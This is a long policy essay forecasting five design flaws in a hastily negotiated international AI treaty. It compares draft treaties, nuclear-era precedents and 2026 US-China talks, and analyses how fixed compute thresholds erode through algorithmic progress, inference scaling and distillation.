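# Design flaws a rushed international AI agreement would be likely to contain

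## What an international AI agreement would contain and where talks stand

In an international agreement to limit AI, states would promise to keep AI development below a stated level, or to let it exceed that level only under supervision. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have started to discuss the risks of AI but have not agreed on any limit.

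A draft with no political backing can still matter, because governments sometimes act fast after a shock. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the most advanced AI work, has drafted a treaty to do so. MIRI's *Summary* of that treaty lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the events that might prompt rapid action. Ministers who wanted an agreement within weeks would probably start from an existing text, cut whatever they could not settle, and sign. The faults of such a document are partly predictable.

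### The parts of an agreement

Arms control treaties tend to have a similar structure, and the draft AI agreements follow it. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles, most of which have precedents in nuclear or chemical weapons agreements. Five parts are relevant here.

Definitions determine what the rest of an agreement applies to, and they can be awkward to write. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an early version of MIRI's draft from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that beforehand, so in practice the draft relies on its training limits, and it presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of those limits is trying to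 build superintelligence.

Obligations are what each state promises to do or prevent. Under MIRI's draft, a state may not train AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and it must stop every company and laboratory on its territory from doing so.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its obligations. MIRI proposes that states move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors can enter. A party that suspected cheating could request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already can.

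An agreement would also need an institution to run it. MIRI proposes one with two layers. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips, review training runs and keep the technical definitions current.

The technical body could update most definitions unless a council member vetoed the change, while fundamental changes would need the council's consensus. A state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others could take steps to ensure that it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

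### Computing, training and weights

Almost every draft measures AI development by the computing it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold, though they set it at very different levels.

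Compute is a popular measure for two reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the amount used gives a rough first indication of which ones might be dangerous. Compute also depends on physical chips, which governments can count at a few points in the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

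Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The drafts mostly restrict training and let people keep using existing models, so inspectors have to be able to tell which of the two a data center's chips are doing.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its general knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection. Treaty drafters usually call the second stage post-training, and its main method is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The *Tentative Draft* sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.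 It also counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which prevents developers from getting around the main limit by improving a powerful older model.

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it once it is released, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish weights.

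Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, and it can pass on a good part of that model's ability with much less computing than the original training took.

### Three treaties that already exist on paper

The most detailed text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The coalition would prohibit large training runs and supervise medium-sized ones. It would also restrict some research, because better methods can make AI more capable without more computing power. It could use sanctions and, as a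 last resort, cyber or military action against states or groups that kept working towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets.

MIRI's *Tentative Draft* would have set up a world agency with a fifteen-seat council that made most decisions by majority vote. Five of the seats were for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the November 2025 version, the council has only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that an agreement can adapt fastest when few parties have to consent to a change. MIRI has since revised the text again.

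Scholefield and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and Martin, an independent researcher, propose a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let development continue above the compute threshold if the developer passed audits of its models, information security and internal governance. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models, would oversee the audits. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up such institutes. An international network of these institutes could pause a project whose risks it judged unacceptable.

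The third text, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, is older and much shorter. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who both work on AI policy, wrote it in 2023. It would in effect cap compute worldwide. States would regulate developers above a lower threshold and ban AI systems outright, including military ones, above a higher one. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The text contains little on verification. States would report their own large stocks of AI hardware, accept that the reports must be checkable, and commit to negotiating in good faith over outside inspectors and an agency to check the reports.

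Of the three, Miotti and Wasil's is probably closest to what frightened governments could sign in a week, since it postpones the hardest bargaining. MIRI's *Tentative Draft* is closest to something inspectors could enforce, but it is not a finished legal instrument. In the notes, its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and call their thresholds guesses. They also leave many details to annexes they have not written.

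### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have signed nothing like these drafts. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many of the other international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

The talks that could lead to a limit are those between the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping touched on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government's official account explicitly mentioned technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

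By the September summit in Washington, the heads of two leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had both said they were slowing their own development. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the arrangement, and analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups were worth having even without a breakthrough.

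In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AI safety talks were due to take place on the sidelines. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese readout had one line on AI, which called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against the technology's security risks and keep it under human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was unimpressed by both statements and thinks that each side's self-interest,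 along with research shared across the border by companies and scientists, may achieve more than a formal accord. Trump had also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so his "guardrails" may mean something well short of a treaty. The dispute over American export controls on AI chips remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

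The only more specific result was a spoken pledge about human involvement in military decisions, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television the next day. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. In the second stage, the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. September's incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement for advance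 notice of training runs.

### Five suspected flaws

With no binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) anywhere in international law, nobody can report how one has failed. Any list of faults is a forecast, and it has to draw on the drafts, on domestic laws that already use similar clauses, and on the record of treaties about other technologies. Five faults seem likely in a text that governments wrote in a hurry:

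1. The definitions would go out of date within a few years or less, because a fixed amount of compute buys more ability as methods improve and a fixed test tells inspectors less as models change.
2. Governments would promise not to build or use AI above a certain level of ability, and no other party would have a reliable way to check.
3. The terms would protect the companies and states that were already ahead on the day of signing.
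4. The text would leave it unclear who answers for an open-weight model once strangers have downloaded and altered it.
5. The parties would have no procedure for changing the text that worked at anything like the speed of the technology.

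## Why an agreement written in haste would have particular flaws

The case for expecting these five flaws rests on how people negotiate when they have weeks instead of years. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A crisis opens a short period in which governments will accept limits they would normally refuse. Once it closes, few of them want to reopen the text, so an agreement that is hard to amend stays as its drafters left it.
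2. Negotiators with a deadline use a measure that already exists, because they have no time to develop and test a better one. For AI that means training compute, or scores on tests that companies already run. Both go out of date.
3. They settle disputes with vague words or by leaving the subject out. Open-weight models are an obvious candidate, since leading Chinese and American developers treat them so differently.
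4. They depend on the people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the leading companies. The terms are then likely to suit those companies.
5. They postpone whatever takes years to build, such as inspection equipment and an agency to use it. The promises take effect anyway, and nobody can check them.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence for the steps is uneven.

### Whether a crisis would produce an agreement

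In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis. They describe a stalemate that better summits cannot fix. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Many other countries want access to the technology more than they want limits on it. A severe shock could change this, because leaders would see the harm of doing nothing and officials could bypass the people who normally block decisions. This opportunity would be brief, because attention would move on and the old interests would regain their influence.

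The paper came out in March 2026, six months before the United States and China set up their AI dialogue, so the stalemate may now be a little less complete than the paper describes.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that crises often produce rules, but that the quality of those rules depends heavily on the institutions and expertise that existed beforehand, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance. Governments used existing central banks and forums to respond to the 2008 financial crisis, but largely improvised their response to the pandemic. They also discuss WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

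AI policy researchers often call an event of this kind a warning shot, and the nuclear industry has had three well-known ones. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 harmed no other country and led to voluntary guidelines. Chernobyl, in 1986, spread fallout across Europe and led to two binding conventions within five months. Fukushima, in 2011, had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

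An AI disaster might create as much urgency as Chernobyl did and still produce no agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers and a suitable institution already exists. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which hosted the 1986 talks, and the United States and China could easily spend the time when an agreement was possible blaming each other.

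If talks did begin, governments would be short of expertise. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them. Governments can borrow experts in an emergency, but some of the tools an agreement might need, such as chips that report how their owners use them, do not exist at scale and could not be designed, manufactured and installed in a month.

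### The Chernobyl conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries wrote both between 21 July and 15 August. The drafts and a record of the final meeting are in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, and the one on notification entered into force a month later.

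The experts had earlier work to build on. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments had given up in the 1960s on a draft treaty on emergency assistance. After Three Mile Island they thought a binding agreement would take too long, so the IAEA issued two sets of voluntary guidelines, in 1984 and 1985. These covered much the same ground as the conventions that replaced them.

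Even so, the notification convention never defines the key phrase in its condition for giving notice. Article 1, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to give notice of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

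The experts noticed that the trigger was vague. The Dutch delegate pointed out that the country where the accident happened would decide both what counted as significant and whether the release was likely to affect anyone else. The Swiss delegate warned that countries would read the phrase very differently, as European governments had just done with international radiation limits after Chernobyl. Canada, Portugal and Luxembourg also complained that the trigger was undefined or imprecise.

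Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a more objective test, under which a state would also have to give notice whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some delegates replied that this went beyond the experts' mandate. Argentina's delegate complained that the draft did not reflect all of the 1985 guidelines, which had a chapter on reportable events. Canada, Portugal and Switzerland wanted the agency's governing bodies to deal with the problem before or after adoption. Six weeks later the General Conference adopted article 1 with the same wording.

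This is good evidence that hurried negotiators settle for vague words, but it does little to show that they quickly adopt an existing measure, because here they had at least the outline of one and chose something looser.

Accidents with nuclear weapons caused the longest argument. Seven countries, including France, India and Japan, wanted to require states to report every nuclear accident that could affect a neighbour. Until the day before the final meeting, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. On the last day the chairman proposed what became article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that article 1 does not cover. The IAEA Bulletin (1998) describes accidents connected with nuclear weapons and weapons tests as the only exception to the duty to notify.

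India's delegate said the drafts had "congenital defects" but did not block them. Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States all indicated they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. An AI agreement could treat military systems or open-weight models the same way, by making optional what other governments had wanted to require.

The experts also left a good deal for later. Sweden's delegate expected neighbouring countries to work out precise trigger levels among themselves. The IAEA's manual on carrying out the conventions first appeared in January 1989. Austria wanted rules on compensating victims in other countries, and governments kept negotiating on that subject until 2004.

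Under the convention's amendment procedure, a majority of the parties can call a conference, and two-thirds of all the parties can then adopt a change. But the change binds only the states that accept it, so a government that preferred the old trigger could keep it.

None of this makes the convention a failure. Sweden's delegate observed that no earlier multilateral agreement had contained binding obligations of this type. The duty to notify extends to military reactors, which was a concession by the nuclear powers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

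### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water looks faster still. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, initialled a text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces the talks to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged private letters about a test ban. The Moscow meeting came nine months after the crisis, so the treaty was hardly an emergency response.

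Ten days were enough for the Moscow talks because the parties had been arguing for years. The Soviet Union had included an end to nuclear testing in its disarmament proposals in May 1955. ADST (2016), which collects American diplomats' recollections, attributes the speed of the talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

Inspection had been the main obstacle to a test ban. Monitors abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections at most, and the United States wanted more, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew that offer but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. That removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's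 *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and negotiators soon settled the remaining terms.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers to go on developing nuclear weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The governments that wrote the rules had kept the testing they needed. If the argument about AI is right, companies and states already in the lead would do roughly the same. The gap was also hard to close. The United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal to extend the ban to all environments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*.

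In one respect, though, the test ban counts against the argument, because its negotiators dropped the part that needed inspectors and kept the part that other countries could monitor from outside. A hurried AI agreement might likewise cover large data centers but not what models can do. However, governments have also agreed to bans without inspections, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits a whole class of weapons. After an AI disaster, the public would probably expect leaders to ban dangerous AI, and a rule about data centers might not satisfy anyone.

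### Slow treaties have similar faults

Treaties that took years to negotiate often have these faults too, which is evidence that haste is not the cause. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came from the same agency and the same disaster but took until June 1994. Some governments wanted it to cover the whole nuclear fuel cycle, including waste, but after long deliberations the negotiators restricted it to civil power plants on land. It relies on peer pressure instead of penalties. Every three years each party submits a report on its own performance, and the others review it.

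The slower work on compensation was less successful. In 1997, governments finished a convention meant to link the existing liability rules into a worldwide system. In its ninth year, it had three parties and was not yet in force. One contributor to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume blames the convention's design, which required any country that wanted the common rules to pay into an international fund as well.

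On this view, the flaws come from the subject of the agreement. States dislike foreign inspectors and guard their military secrets just as much in the eighth year of talks as in the fourth week. The test ban supports this objection, since years of negotiation had failed to settle the dispute over inspections and a few more months in Moscow would probably not have settled it either.

The objection is weaker against the undefined trigger of 1986. Several delegations wanted a clearer trigger, and two possible sources for one were available at the talks. Some governments may well have preferred the vagueness. France's delegate said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their security. But Argentina had asked for technical committees to keep working on the definition of a reportable event, and a later deadline would at least have given them the chance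 to do so.

Time pressure can also improve a text. When the American delegate accepted the clause on other accidents, he cited world public opinion and said it would be irresponsible not to compromise. A less hurried negotiation might have produced a text that didn't mention those accidents. A soft agreement can still be useful, too. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and IAEA lawyers judged that its reviews had worked better than sceptics expected.

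Haste mostly adds untested definitions and questions that drafters meant to revisit to the faults that politics already causes. Some of these flaws were tolerable in the nuclear conventions because reactors change slowly. A power plant built before Chernobyl was still much the same machine in 1994, when the safety convention was adopted. An AI definition that governments planned to sharpen eight years later would by then describe systems that hardly anyone used.

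Haste therefore seems to explain outdated definitions and silence about open-weight models better than it explains promises that no one can check or terms that favour the leaders. Governments could write those last two flaws into an AI agreement however long they took.

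## Compute limits that go out of date

An agreement written in a few weeks would probably state its main limit as a fixed number of FLOP. That number might be reasonable on the day of signing, but it would become less so every month as training methods improved.

### Why drafters choose training compute

Training compute is useful to a regulator partly because it depends on chips that governments can count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that outsiders can also detect large training runs, because these need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity, and that governments can keep scarce advanced chips from particular buyers.

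Counting the compute in a training run is simple enough to explain to a minister. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take roughly a month to reach 10^25 operations (FLOP). A developer can also estimate the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

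The advance estimate of compute is valuable because nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. They prefer compute as the measure partly for this reason, and they also point out that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought to test for.

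The rough link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept that compute thresholds are an imprecise way to sort models by risk, but defend them as simple. However, a scaling law describes a single training method, and a better method produces a more capable model with the same compute.

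### How a fixed number fails in both directions

Developers keep spending more on training, and the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months, according to Ansari's hardware paper. A compute threshold that covers only a few exceptional models when it is set will therefore cover ordinary commercial ones after a few years.

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Developers would eventually be able to train a model as capable as the one that frightened the negotiators while staying below the compute threshold, and they would then have no obligations to the inspectors.

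A higher compute threshold catches fewer harmless models but is more likely to miss dangerous ones, and a lower threshold does the opposite. How much harm each error does depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only safety tests and reports, catching too many models wastes money and officials' time. If it triggers a ban, catching too many models outlaws useful, harmless systems. Missing a dangerous model is bad under either kind of rule.

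### How long a limit lasts

A short calculation shows how quickly a limit can fail. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes C FLOP to train on the day of signing, and that the agreement bans training above T. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the ability needs C/g^t. The limit stops working when that equals T, which gives:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

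*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^25, C/T is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.30.

- At g = 3, t = 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years.
- At g = 60, t = 2.30/4.09, or about 0.56 years, which is roughly 7 months.

Seven months is very little time for a treaty. Even the 1986 notification convention needed six months after Chernobyl to enter into force.

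Because the formula uses a logarithm, each tenfold cut in the limit makes it last about 2.1 years longer at the slow rate. A limit meant to last ten years at that rate would have to start at about 1/59,000 of the compute the ability needs now. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the level at which supervision of training begins under MIRI's draft.

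The calculation treats C as known, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. If the true figure were 10^25 instead of 10^26, a limit of 10^25 would leave no margin even on the first day. The rate g could also change after signing, falling if governments restricted research or rising if AI systems took over more of the work of improving AI.

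### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 probably arises because researchers differ in what they count as the same ability. In a 2024 study that Barnett cites, Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict text with a given accuracy. That amount halved about every eight months, slightly less than a threefold efficiency gain each year.

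A model's accuracy at predicting text reflects almost none of what post-training adds. In figures that Anthropic released in December 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, all had the same pretraining loss. Yet their score on the company's index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An estimate of progress based on text prediction would miss that improvement, which would show up in one based on the finished models' test scores.

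Developers sometimes train models with particular tests in mind, so test scores can make a model look more efficient than it would be on unfamiliar work.

The estimates may also differ because catching up is easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. The follower's total excludes the compute that went into the leader's model, so the follower seems remarkably efficient.

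It isn't obvious which rate a treaty should assume. Someone who wanted to break a limit would usually be repeating what others had already done, which is a reason to assume a higher rate. But if the agreement worked, no new leading models would appear above the limit for anyone to copy. Perhaps the most likely pattern is that the limit erodes quickly in the first year or two, while developers learn what they can from the strongest existing models, and more slowly after that.

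### Inference scaling, distillation and reuse

Algorithmic progress wears a limit down gradually. Developers also have techniques that can get around it in a single step.

Inference scaling improves a model's performance by using more compute each time someone runs it, for example to write out longer reasoning or to make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times more inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times more pretraining. As a rule of thumb, he uses a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. Using 10,000 times more inference compute would then help about as much as 630 times more pretraining, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26.

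Pistillo and Villalobos reach similar figures. In their review, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually makes up for cutting training compute by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, it can make up for a cut by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this requires 100,000 to a million times more inference compute.

Ord noted in early 2025 that many techniques for boosting a model with extra compute at each use stopped helping beyond a certain point, although laboratories were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The method works best where a program can check the answer or the task has many steps. Someone has to pay for the extra compute at every use, which rules out mass deployment of a heavily boosted model, but a person planning a single cyberattack might need only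 a few uses.

The existing thresholds do not address any of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's rules, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them covers inference.

An international agreement could do a little better than these laws if it also monitored chips. Barnett points out that if reaching a dangerous level required a lot of inference compute, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors might already be monitoring those clusters.

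Distillation is harder to handle. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with kickstarting and reincarnation, two related methods that use an existing model to speed up the training of a new one. They suggest that regulators assume compute savings of up to about tenfold. In the example above, a tenfold saving would use up the whole margin between 10^26 and 10^25 on the day of signing. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the executive order made clear whether the older model's compute counts if that model was below the threshold.

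A developer can also add parameters to a small trained model and continue training it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch. The larger saving equals about 16 months of algorithmic progress at the slower rate.

Defining what counts as training is a further complication. Ord describes how laboratories can let a model reason at great length and then train its successor on the best results. The compute used to generate that material looks like inference, but it is used to train the next model. A treaty that counted only the final training run would leave out this compute.

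### The limits in the draft treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds compute thresholds in four of them. These are the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues; the pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues that came after the short treaty of 2023; and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre.

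The last two columns apply the formula to each ban, again for an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP at signing.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Lifetime at g = 3 | Lifetime at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | None: already allowed under licence | None |
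| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None: already allowed under licence | None |

The strictest ban sets its compute limit a thousand times lower than the loosest, and the thresholds for supervision are just as far apart. At the slow rate of algorithmic progress, a thousandfold gap corresponds to 6.3 years of progress. People who broadly agree about the danger therefore place its starting point several years of progress apart.

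Part of the disagreement is about aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop development slightly below its current level. They note that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so their limit would forbid training such models again. They chose it because a limit that is too high could be disastrous, and because models trained with that much compute will be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would let development continue under licence and ban only much larger runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as a typical starting point and seem to attach less importance to the exact figure.

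The rest of the disagreement exists because no experiment has shown where dangerous abilities begin. Ministers with a deadline would therefore have no technical basis for choosing between 10^24 and 10^27, and they might well settle on whatever limit kept their own companies' current models legal.

A lower compute limit lasts longer but covers many more developers. Koopmanschap and Barten show that once dangerous training fits in small facilities, inspectors also have more trouble finding those facilities.

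Two of the proposals also cap how fast a cluster may run. The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre's starts at 10^20. At 10^19, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed cap is much the tighter limit for anyone in a hurry. It also applies to the experiments a laboratory runs between its big training runs, which a limit on each run does not cover.

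### The European Union's 10^25 line

The EU's AI Act is the most useful test of a compute threshold in law, because it sets a fixed number and includes a quick way to change it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

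In December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos used a public database from the research group Epoch AI and found that around 20 models appeared to be over the compute threshold. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). An exact current total is hard to give because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

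Requests to change the threshold began early. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one, to spare local companies some of the work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and other experts supported a revision that would also let developers argue that their model was not dangerous. According to Ansari's hardware paper, a paper by Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 with regular reviews.

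The European Commission can act on such requests without a new law. It can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which does not need a full parliamentary vote, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also add benchmarks, or decide that a particular model below the threshold poses a systemic risk.

The Commission was slow to use its power to change the threshold. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but by April 2026 it still had not committed to one, although the rules were due to become enforceable that August. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, dated September 2026, still gives 10^25 as the threshold in force.

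The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023. Even at the slow rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 27-fold in three years. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. France and Germany were worried that the threshold would cover too many models, but raising it to 10^26 would have made it miss even more of the capable ones.

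The EU's experience is only a partial guide to a treaty. Exceeding the EU's compute threshold brings duties rather than a ban, so an outdated number has been more of an irritation than a danger. The Commission is also a single institution with clear legal authority and specialist staff. An international body that needed the US and China to agree would find it harder to update a threshold.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

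On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less. The Chinese news outlets 机器之心 and IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026) reported the same figures the next day.

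California's AI safety law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked in December 2024, no known model had passed it. Two years later, most of one leading company's new models still had not passed it, although far more capable systems were on the market.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, soon gave a stronger version of the claim, describing McCandlish's statement as covering Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the compute behind large models, replied that McCandlish had said most of the *released* models. The largest models, in the Mythos and Fable series, could therefore have used more compute. Nesov's reading is more careful. The post adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the total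 includes post-training, so the low figure does not come from leaving out reinforcement learning.

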